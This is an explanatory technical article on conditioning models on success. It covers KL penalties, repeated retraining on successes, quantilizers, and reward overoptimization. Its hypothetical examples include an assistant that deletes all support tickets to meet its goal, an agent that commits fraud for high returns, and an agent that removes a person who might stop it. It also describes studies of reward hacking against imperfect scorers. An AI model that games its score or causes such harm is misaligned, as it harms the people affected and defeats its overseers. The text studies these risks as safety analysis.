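The target approaches π₊ as the temperature falls. It keeps the three-to-one ratio between the two kinds of correct function because both receive the same reward.

#### What happens without the penalty

Without the penalty, training need not preserve that ratio. Any mixture of correct functions earns the maximum reward, so training may settle on a single one, and a tiny difference in reward is enough to decide which. If calling the ready-made function earned 1.01 instead of 1, the best policy without a penalty would always call it. With the penalty at a temperature of 0.2, the share of correct functions that call it would rise only from 25% to 26%.

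Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story writing and code in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. They stress that even a perfect reward and unlimited exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

Variety can be useful even to someone who wants only one working median function. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that some people may not care about variety, but reply that a full distribution also indicates how uncertain the model is. Variety also protects against a bad scorer. Under the careless tests, functions that don't average the two middle values earn full reward, so training without a penalty could settle on one of them and never be right for lists of even length. The penalised target at a low temperature would still be correct 71% of the time.

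They also argue that this kind of training works because of the penalty, not the pursuit of reward. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that train a model towards a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. They say developers should first decide what distribution they want and then choose a way to approximate it. A careless test suite is a mistake in choosing the distribution, while too few samples or too little training is a mistake in approximating it.

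#### Where training falls short of the posterior

The Bayesian description applies to the best solution of the objective, which training may not reach. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual algorithms minimise a form of KL divergence that can stay small even when a model drops some kinds of good answer. For the median function, a model that never calls the ready-made function is only 0.29 nats from π₊ by this measure, although it omits a quarter of the correct answers.

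*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In experiments it cites, models trained with the penalty gained more of the measured reward for the same KL divergence, but no more of what the developers actually wanted. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in such training regularly rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

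Training also requires access to the model's weights, which many developers who build on commercial models don't have. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence between reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference to simulate the effect of training on these models by sampling, which again requires extra computation for each answer.

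## What changes when a model is retrained on its own successes?

Conditioning a model on success once gives it a mild preference for better actions. Repeatedly retraining it on its own successes turns that preference into a search for the best action. In each round, the model plays new episodes, keeps the successful ones and learns to imitate them. If the conditioning is exact and the definition of success stays the same, repeating this leads to an optimal policy. Trained networks can fall short of that because they stop choosing actions whose successes never appear in their samples. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives language models new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. Most measurements so far support the second view.

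### How repetition compounds

In the commuter example, 90% of commuters on the back road arrive on time, against 50% on the highway. Each round of conditioning therefore multiplies the odds of the back road by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Suppose every new group of commuters copies the punctual members of the last one:

| Rounds | Probability of the back road | On time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 66.0% |
| 1 | 0.545 | 71.8% |
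| 2 | 0.684 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 0.926 | 87.1% |
| 10 | 0.996 | 89.8% |

For a single decision, the policy after k rounds is:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(success | a)ᵏ

This is exponential tilting with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward and a temperature of 1/k, so more rounds have the same effect as a lower temperature. The prior's influence fades in the same way. If one commuter in a million had used the back road, it would still overtake the highway in round 24. When success rates are close, the better option takes longer to dominate. With the two slot machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the better arm takes about 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

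Repeated retraining also reduces the damage from luck. In the gambling environment, the safe action always returns 1 and the small gamble returns 1 half the time, so each round of fresh episodes doubles the odds of the safe action relative to the gamble. Repetition does not correct a bad definition of success. If a long shot is the only action that ever reaches the requested return, the first round removes the reliable action and later rounds cannot bring it back.

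Plans with several steps can get worse before they get better. In the three cards game, three diamonds always win and a heart opening wins half the time:

| Rounds | Probability of opening with a diamond | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round of retraining makes the best opening, a diamond, rarer. After that round, opening with a diamond always wins, so its odds double every round. The win rate rises in every round, including the first. In the version that needs ten diamonds, the probability of opening with a diamond first falls to 1/257, then takes eight more rounds to return to 1/2.

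### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states, actions and steps and a yes/no reward at the end. The theorem assumes that the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the formula above concentrates the policy on the best actions. Once the later choices are close to optimal, the same argument applies to the step before.

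According to the proof, equally good actions also keep their original ratio. That holds for a single decision but can fail over several steps. Suppose two equally common openings can both lead to a guaranteed win. After the first, any move wins, while the second needs one particular reply, which random players find half the time. The first round makes the easy opening twice as common. Both openings then always win, so the ratio stays at two to one. Repeated conditioning favours plans that the original players found easy to finish, even over plans that are just as good.

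Russo leaves open whether the repeated procedure converges. He warns that it could stall at a poor policy because nothing forces the model to explore. Limited sampling makes this a practical problem. In the ten-diamond game, a batch of 100 random games has a 91% chance of containing no ten-diamond win. A model that fitted such a batch perfectly would never open with a diamond again, and the theorem's assumption would no longer hold.

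Douglas and colleagues tried the procedure on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on victory and had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it on those games and repeated the process. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the figures are averages over four repetitions of the experiment:

| | Asked to win, going first | Asked to win, going second | No request, going first | No request, going second |
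|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.328 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.318 |

The second round of retraining added little, although the model still had room to improve, since a perfect player who goes first beats a random opponent almost every time. Two rounds are too few to test a theorem about the limit of repeated retraining. The columns without a request show that retraining also made part of the requested behavior the default. The model came to play much better as first player, the position it always had in the retraining games, even when it wasn't asked to win.

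### One step of imitation is a step of reinforcement learning

Russo shows that repeated conditioning contains REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, as a special case. REINFORCE adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the success rate fastest, the policy gradient. Write ρ for the success rate and ℓ for the loss from imitating successful episodes. If the current policy has just produced those episodes, then:

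−∇ℓ = ∇ρ / ρ

REINFORCE and imitation of successful episodes update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of each episode's actions by the reward (1 or 0) and averages over all episodes. Imitation averages the same gradients over the successful episodes alone, so its update equals the REINFORCE update divided by ρ, the share of episodes that succeeded.

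In the commuter example, the imitation gradient also equals the gradient of the on-time rate divided by the on-time rate. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of taking the back road through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At p = 0.4, the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.24. The on-time rate is 0.5 + 0.4p = 0.66, so its gradient is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. The imitation gradient is the back road's share among on-time commuters minus its current probability, 0.545 − 0.4 = 0.145, which matches 0.096/0.66.

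Conditioning and reinforcement learning are therefore two extremes of one procedure, differing in how many training steps the model takes on each batch of episodes before collecting the next. One step per batch gives REINFORCE, while with many steps the model approaches π₊, the success-conditioned version of the policy that produced the batch. Russo points out that collecting and labelling episodes often takes far more resources than extra training steps, which is a reason to reuse each batch.

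### When every round mixes several goals

Upside-down reinforcement learning also retrains on its own episodes, but it relabels each episode with whatever the agent achieved. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that this version is not guaranteed to reach the optimum and can move away from it.

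Their example has the same numbers as the robot that throws balls into two bins, where each throw lands in its own bin 60% of the time. An agent that starts with the optimal policy succeeds 60% of the time, but falls to 52% after one round of relabelling and retraining, as the robot did. An agent that starts by choosing at random rises from 50% to 52%. Further rounds change neither result, so "diverge" here means leaving the optimum, not behaving erratically.

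With one fixed goal, the odds of the better action would grow by a factor of 1.5 every round. Pooling the two goals resets the odds to even before each round multiplies them. Štrupl and colleagues show that the same failure occurs whenever the best action in some state differs between two goals and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. More data and more rounds don't prevent this failure.

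In deterministic environments the algorithm converges, and *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* proves that it stays near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In the two-goal example, if each action reached its own goal 99% of the time, the agent would settle at reaching its goal 98% of the time, when the best possible is 99%. The 2022 analysis also leaves out the practical algorithm's preference for high-scoring episodes. That preference selects for success, which may partly explain why working versions do better than the theory suggests.

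### Retraining a decision transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, put a decision transformer into a similar loop. After ordinary training on recorded data, the agent plays an episode with a request for twice the expert's return. The program relabels the episode with the return it actually earned, puts it in a buffer in place of the oldest one, and trains the network again. A lower limit on the randomness of the actions keeps the agent exploring. These are some of the scores before and after 200,000 further steps of experience:

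| Task and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 67.0 | 97.5 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Walker, training history | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| AntMaze, simplest maze | 53.1 | 88.5 |

The first Hopper dataset accounts for about 60% of the total improvement across the eight locomotion datasets. IQL, a value-based method, started with higher scores than the sequence predictor but gained little, so the two methods ended with similar scores.

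As in tic-tac-toe, the request mattered less after retraining. Before retraining, the Hopper agent's return rose with the requested return over most of the range. Afterwards, it stopped rising once the request reached about a tenth of expert performance. Zheng, Zhang and Grover suggest that the network had concentrated on a single policy. They leave convergence as an open question.

The loop works badly when the original data are poor. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a one-step task in which the action is a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but the recorded actions all lie near the ends, where rewards are low. When asked for a high return, the network produces an arbitrary action, and training on the relabelled action teaches it only how to get another low return.

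A learned value function would help here because it estimates how the reward changes with the action. The decision transformer instead learns how the action changes with the requested return. When Yan and colleagues added a value function's gradient to the training, the agent found the peak. Gradually raising the requested return did not solve the problem well. They report that adding a similar gradient improves results on larger tasks, especially after training on low-reward data.

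### Language models that learn from their correct answers

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the loop to written reasoning. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, and its developers fine-tune it on the attempts that end in correct answers. Russo lists later uses of the same idea. Developers have trained models on the tool calls that improved the models' predictions, and DeepSeek used successful answers to stabilise the reinforcement learning of its R1 model.

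The theoretical paper *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can consistently earn reward for correct answers while relying on wrong intermediate steps. It also proves that training can fail on very simple combinations of skills when the starting model is poor, because correct early steps then lead to a correct answer too rarely, which is also the problem in the diamond opening.

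### New solutions, or likelier ones?

We learn little about language models from the theorem's assumption about support, because these models give every sequence of tokens some probability. Even a very weak model would eventually write a correct proof. In practice, a correct solution has to appear within a feasible number of samples.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer.

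Two imaginary problems, A and B, show why k matters. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%. The trained model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did.

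Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model did for 23 of the 25 it solved. They also report that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning.

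#### Why training loses solutions

Sampling is one likely cause of the losses. If training draws eight answers per problem, a problem the model solves 1% of the time produces no successes in 92% of batches, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. Exact conditioning could not cause the losses, because it would raise the success rate on both imaginary problems to 100%.

Another cause is that reinforcement learning updates the model in small steps, unlike exact conditioning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that these steps can amplify existing differences in probability between equally correct answers. In the median example, exact conditioning keeps the three-to-one ratio between the two correct versions. Suppose instead that training adjusts three scores, one for each correct version and one shared by all the wrong functions. The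 policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability, so the more common version gains faster. By the time 99% of the functions are correct, the ratio has grown to about 39 to one.

The loss of alternative solutions seems to happen mostly at the start of an answer. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) compares four trained models with their base models and finds that first-token probabilities shifted between 10 and 107 times as much as those in the middle of the answer. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), trained models became less likely to begin alternative solutions to arithmetic problems but could still complete them. Inserting a minimal opening step into a model's own failed attempts produced a valid solution 17.6% of the time, so the models can still reach solutions that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

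#### Replies and later measurements

One reply is that the training was too short or used the wrong problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training has no good way to get past the base model's limits, because problems the model never solves provide no reward to learn from. It argues that training on problems in a controlled order, called a curriculum, can extend those limits.

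Retraining on solutions to short problems could help a model solve longer ones. Suppose a problem takes ten correct steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so there would be almost no successes to train on. If practice on two-step problems raised the success rate per step to 90%, the model would solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Pass@k would count this as a new ability, although the base model could already perform every step.

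Counting the problems that only one of the two models solves can separate such gains from losses, which an average pass@k hides. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly sorts problems into four groups by whether they are solved by both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for gains in 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All of them started from models that already reasoned at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had left largely open. Yang split each improvement in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

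- **Finishing:** the model answers before it runs out of tokens more often.
- **Reliability:** its finished answers are correct more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Most of the gain came from finishing more answers when tokens were scarce, and from answering more reliably when the base model had enough tokens. Solving problems beyond the base model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of those gains held up when he sampled more answers or read the solutions.

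A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Eight attempts therefore make it easy to count a problem as beyond the base model, so finding so little reach supports Yue and colleagues. But reach is a net figure, so losses could offset some real gains, and neither study covers models larger than 32 billion parameters. Yang also notes that other researchers report more solvable problems after prolonged training.

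Supplying the missing knowledge during training has not clearly helped either. Yang tried five ways of giving a model with 8 billion parameters the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. None demonstrably improved on plain reinforcement learning on new problems.

Even rewards that carry no information can sometimes improve a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to arithmetic problems at random. In one experiment, a model's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, though the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. An earlier version of the model, trained on identical answers and rewards, reached at most 9.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can draw out abilities that a model has but doesn't use. Picking the best run uses information about correct answers, so the averages are safer evidence.

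Their results also show that a low starting score is a poor guide to what retraining can achieve. Two versions of the model began at 3.5% accuracy. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

Some problems go from never solved to solved during training. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) studies these cases in mathematics and proposes giving extra weight to certain failed answers. According to the paper, the extra weight may not help when a model rarely comes close to a correct solution.

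## Does conditioning on success exert an optimizer's pressure?

Conditioning on success exerts an optimizer's pressure, which is stronger when success is rarer. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, exact conditioning can make a harmful plan at most a hundred times as likely. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a harmful plan that was equally rare can become certain. Chance events, repeated selection and errors in the model can weaken this limit on how much more likely harm becomes. In experiments on scored answers, mild selection improves the answers, but heavy selection for an imperfect score can make them worse again.

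### A limit on harmful plans

Let S be the event that an episode counts as a success, and B the event that it contains a harmful plan. Episodes that are both harmful and successful can't be more common than harmful episodes, so:

P(B | S) = P(B and S) / P(S) ≤ P(B) / P(S)

Suppose the unconditioned model produces a harmful plan once in a million episodes. Optimization pressure is −log₂ P(S), so the limit depends on the success rate as follows:

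| Success rate before conditioning | Optimization pressure | Highest possible rate of harm after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | No limit |

Each bit of pressure can at most double the chance of harm. The chance reaches the limit only if every harmful plan counts as a success, as Bayes' rule shows:

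P(B | S) = P(B) × P(S | B) / P(S)

Suppose a support assistant succeeds when no tickets remain open, which happens in 1% of episodes. It deletes all the tickets in one episode in a million. Deletion always succeeds, so conditioning on success makes it a hundred times as common. If a check caught 99% of deletions and counted them as failures, deletions would succeed as often as the average episode, and conditioning would leave their frequency at one in a million.

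### Quantilizers

A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from sampling the top 10% is at most 10 times that from sampling the trusted distribution itself, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

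This is the same limit, with "the action is in the top fraction q" as the success event and q as its probability. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and summing then gives the limit on average cost.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Suppose a designer suspects that any action might do hidden harm, and so lets no action become more than 100 times as likely as it was originally. To maximize the expected score within this limit, the designer makes the highest-scoring actions 100 times as likely, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to 1. Those actions make up the top 1% of the original distribution, so the result is a quantilizer.

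Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-100 can therefore make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it was originally.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against a rare harm. Suppose training raises the probability of one plan from one in a trillion to 1% and leaves the other plans in their original proportions. The divergence is:

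0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 0.22 nats

The plan is now ten billion times as likely as before, whereas conditioning on an event that produces the same divergence could make it at most 1.25 times as likely.

#### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

Carey divides true performance into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and demonstrators lose k to it on average, then:

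true performance of the quantilizer ≥ its average score − k/q

The guarantee assumes that the demonstrators behave well in the ways the score doesn't measure. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't omit mistakes they often make themselves.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer that keeps the top half by score might keep only the harmful actions. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, quantilization has no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest choice.

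The guarantee also requires the average hidden cost to be finite. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from models such as GPT, says that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit, but such costs can still have a finite average. Records may not reveal that average. If a disaster happens once in a million actions, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 recorded actions include none.

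### When the limit fails

The limit applies to the model's probabilities, not to how often people act harmfully. The model might give a harmful plan a probability of one in a thousand even if only one person in a million ever carried it out.

The pressure also has to be calculated from the success rate on the prompt in question. A model that solves half of all problems may solve a particular problem only once in a million attempts. On that problem, conditioning on success applies about 20 bits of pressure, whereas a calculation from the average rate would give one bit.

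#### Many selections in a row

Selecting separately at every decision multiplies the limits on how much selection can raise an action's probability. Suppose a trading assistant picks each day's trade from the top tenth of what human traders would do. The most aggressive trades are always in the top tenth, and six of them in a row would crash the market. If human traders choose independently each day and make such a trade one day in ten, they make six in a row in one six-day period in a million. If the top tenth contains only such trades, the assistant makes six in a row in every six-day period.

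Conditioning once on the result of the whole period would be much safer. If a tenth of all periods counted as successes, the chance of a crash could rise to at most 1 in 100,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives a similar warning about correlated trading days, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

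Retraining a model on its own successes has the same multiplying effect. If each round keeps the top tenth of new episodes, six rounds can make a plan a million times as likely.

#### Bad luck along the way

In a stochastic environment, the limit applies to the predicted trajectories but not to what happens when an agent acts on the predictions. To see why, we can compare how often the success-conditioned agent and the data policy produce the same trajectory. Both face the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel and leave only the actions:

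P(τ, agent) / P(τ, data policy) = π₊(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁) × π₊(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂) × …

Each of these ratios equals Q(s, a) / V(s), where Q is the data policy's chance of success after the action and V is its chance before it. The product is therefore:

Q(s₁, a₁) / V(s₁) × Q(s₂, a₂) / V(s₂) × …

In a deterministic environment, an action leads to one known state, so Q(s₁, a₁) equals V(s₂). Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the product simplifies to P(S | τ) / P(S), which is at most 1/P(S).

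When transitions are random, Q(s₁, a₁) averages over all the states that might come next, while V(s₂) depends on the one that did. After bad luck, V(s₂) is smaller than Q(s₁, a₁), so the terms no longer cancel and the product can far exceed 1/P(S).

Suppose couriers set out each morning to deliver a parcel. On 99% of mornings the road is clear and they arrive on time. On the rest, a barrier blocks the road. Nearly all couriers then turn back and arrive late, but one in 10,000 drives through the barrier and arrives on time.

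| | Success-conditioned prediction | Agent that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked mornings | About 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Drives through the barrier when blocked | Always | Always |
| Drives through the barrier overall | About 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

Punctual couriers almost never met a barrier, so the prediction contains hardly any harm. But the agent meets one on 1% of mornings, and every courier who was punctual on such a morning drove through it, so the agent does too. Conditioning on an event that happens 99% of the time applies only 0.015 bits of pressure, but here it makes this harm 10,000 times as common as it was in the records.

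A program could prevent this by dropping the request for success once the predicted chance of success falls too low. For a language model that only writes text, the limit holds for any given prompt if the conditioning is exact, but it can fail if the model uses tools or talks with other people.

### Fixed targets, percentiles and tilting

How a user asks for success also affects how much harm conditioning can cause. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* distinguishes three ways to make an agent from a generative model. A satisficer conditions on a fixed return that the user would be happy with. A quantilizer conditions on a return in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far. An optimizer uses exponential tilting, which favours higher returns without a cut-off.

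Suppose a model writes investment plans. Of these plans, 90% earn nothing, 9% earn $1,000 and nearly all the rest earn $2,000. One plan in a million commits fraud and earns $30,000. With rewards and temperatures in thousands of dollars, the chance of fraud is:

| Request | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|
| A return of exactly $2,000 | 0 |
| A return in the top 1% | 0.01% |
| Exponential tilting, temperature 4 | 0.17% |
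| Exponential tilting, temperature 2 | 75% |
| Exponential tilting, temperature 1 | Over 99.99% |

The effect of tilting depends on how much the fraudulent plan earns. If fraud earned $60,000 instead, the chance of fraud at temperature 4 would rise from 0.17% to about 76%, while the chance under the percentile request would stay the same. This makes tilting the closest of the three to ordinary optimization. Tilting has a fixed limit only if rewards have a known maximum.

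Retraining raises a percentile target as the agent improves, but not a fixed one. The fixed target is therefore the most cautious choice, provided that ordinary plans can reach it. If only fraud can earn exactly $30,000, for example, asking for that amount would select fraud every time.

### Is conditioning safer than optimization?

#### The case for safety

The case for conditioning depends on what the prior contains. An image generator asked for a cat usually draws an ordinary cat, whereas a search for the image that a classifier scores highest as "cat" tends to find a jumble of fur and ears. Similarly, a predictor trained on human plans should mostly return human-looking plans, even when the user asks for good ones.

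Human records also reflect values that nobody wrote into the score. If cleaners in the records never throw away documents they find on a desk, a model conditioned on a tidy office will rarely do so either. If the model is retrained on its own episodes, a new harmful strategy may stay rare for several rounds, giving people time to notice it.

Exponential tilting maximises reward minus a penalty for divergence from the prior, as shown earlier, which is a mathematical objection to drawing such a sharp line between conditioning and optimization. But the maximum is over distributions of plans rather than individual plans. A sample from the best distribution can be quite ordinary, and the highest-scoring plan may have almost no probability in it.

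#### The doubt about usefulness

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A single sample from a model of good people is about as safe and as capable as a good person, so it is unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Selecting rarer outputs adds capability by moving away from the distribution people trust.

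The post also points out that this selection takes a lot of computation for the few bits of pressure it adds. Twenty bits take about a million attempts. The post suggests that the computation would be better used to train a larger model for longer.

A commenter on the post says that quantilizers should be compared with maximisers, not with plain generative models. They are more worried that the training distribution may already be unsafe, and suggest that training a second model on the selected outputs could reduce the overhead.

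Power and danger rise together in the worst case, but not always. By Bayes' rule, selecting for success makes harm more common only when harmful plans succeed more often than average. A mathematics assistant with a reliable proof checker could become much more capable without becoming more harmful, whereas the support assistant's definition of success rewarded the harm directly.

Taylor also proposed a version that limits the quantilizer's impact only in a chosen domain. MIRI describes this as a way to gain more of the benefits of maximising without proportional downsides. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doesn't judge whether it works, because its author couldn't follow the argument.

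#### Matching the pressure to the score

Soft optimization refers to methods that deliberately stop short of the highest score. Its defenders argue that an agent should select for a high score only as strongly as the score's reliability justifies. Carey's guarantee shows how this could work.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score overrates ordinary plans by 0.01 on average. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is:

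1 − q/2 − 0.01/q

| Fraction kept | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Top 14% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 0.995 | −0.005 |

Keeping about 14% of plans, or 2.8 bits of optimization pressure, gives the best guarantee. Keeping fewer raises the score but weakens the guarantee. If the average error were a hundred times smaller, the best fraction would fall only tenfold, to 1.4%.

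The calculation requires a reliable estimate of the score's error on ordinary plans, and rare errors are easy to miss. In practice, developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more pressure to get slightly better results, and may discover the safe limit only after passing it.

#### When the danger is in the problem

Another view is that the problem itself makes plans dangerous, whichever method is used to find them. If every plan that reaches a goal is harmful, then P(B | S) = 1, and even weak selection for success will find a harmful plan. A modest goal may not help, because someone might want to stop the agent, and the plan most likely to succeed might be to remove that person.

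In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a strong version of this claim for agents that maximise a fixed score based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, nearly any such score leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to provide an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

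Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted, so it could do little damage. They also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

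The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the highest-scoring policy. A success-conditioned predictor instead samples successful plans in proportion to their prior probability. If the prior contains 1,000 equally likely harmless ways to succeed for every harmful one, conditioning picks a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. If a harmful one scores even slightly higher than the rest, a maximiser picks it every time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many harmless ways to succeed remain as goals become harder, which no general theorem can settle.

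### Nonsense or powerful plans?

People disagree about what a model would produce if conditioned on an almost impossible outcome. Some expect nonsense, because conditioning on it selects for the model's mistakes. Others expect a capable enough model to produce plans with large effects on the world.

The answer depends on whether the model's errors are more common than real successes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trajectories a model generates is nonsense that it labels as a success:

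| Rate of real success | Share of nonsense after conditioning |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

For the last row, the calculation is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) = 0.99. For 90% of the results to be genuine at that success rate, the model would need to produce mislabelled nonsense less than once in nine million trajectories.

Both predictions can therefore be right, for different models. A weak model's errors give some accidental protection against powerful plans, though its nonsense could also do harm if a program carried it out. Greater accuracy removes this protection, and an outside check has much the same effect, because it can reject nonsense that the model wrongly associates with success.

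### What happens when selection gets stronger

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how selecting for an imperfect score affects the quality of a language model's answers. The researchers used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

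True quality first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, the results follow these formulas:

Best-of-n: gain in true quality = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain in true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 14 bits by the usual formula.

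Random error in the scores can't explain the fall on its own. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement, so this kind of error never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the smaller models must have made errors of another kind.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in quality, so they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Bits of KL are a sensible measure of pressure within one method, but a model trained to a divergence of 20 bits hasn't necessarily undergone the same selection as the best of a million samples.

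#### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses conditioning directly. It models the score as true value plus an independent error. When the score must exceed an ever higher threshold, the effect on true value depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If large errors become rare quickly enough, and true value has no upper limit, conditioning on higher and higher scores raises true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, and true value has a lighter tail, the gain in true value eventually shrinks to nothing. For example, a normally distributed true value exceeds its average by six standard deviations about once in a billion answers. If an error that large occurs once in 10,000 answers, nearly every answer that scores that high does so because of an error.

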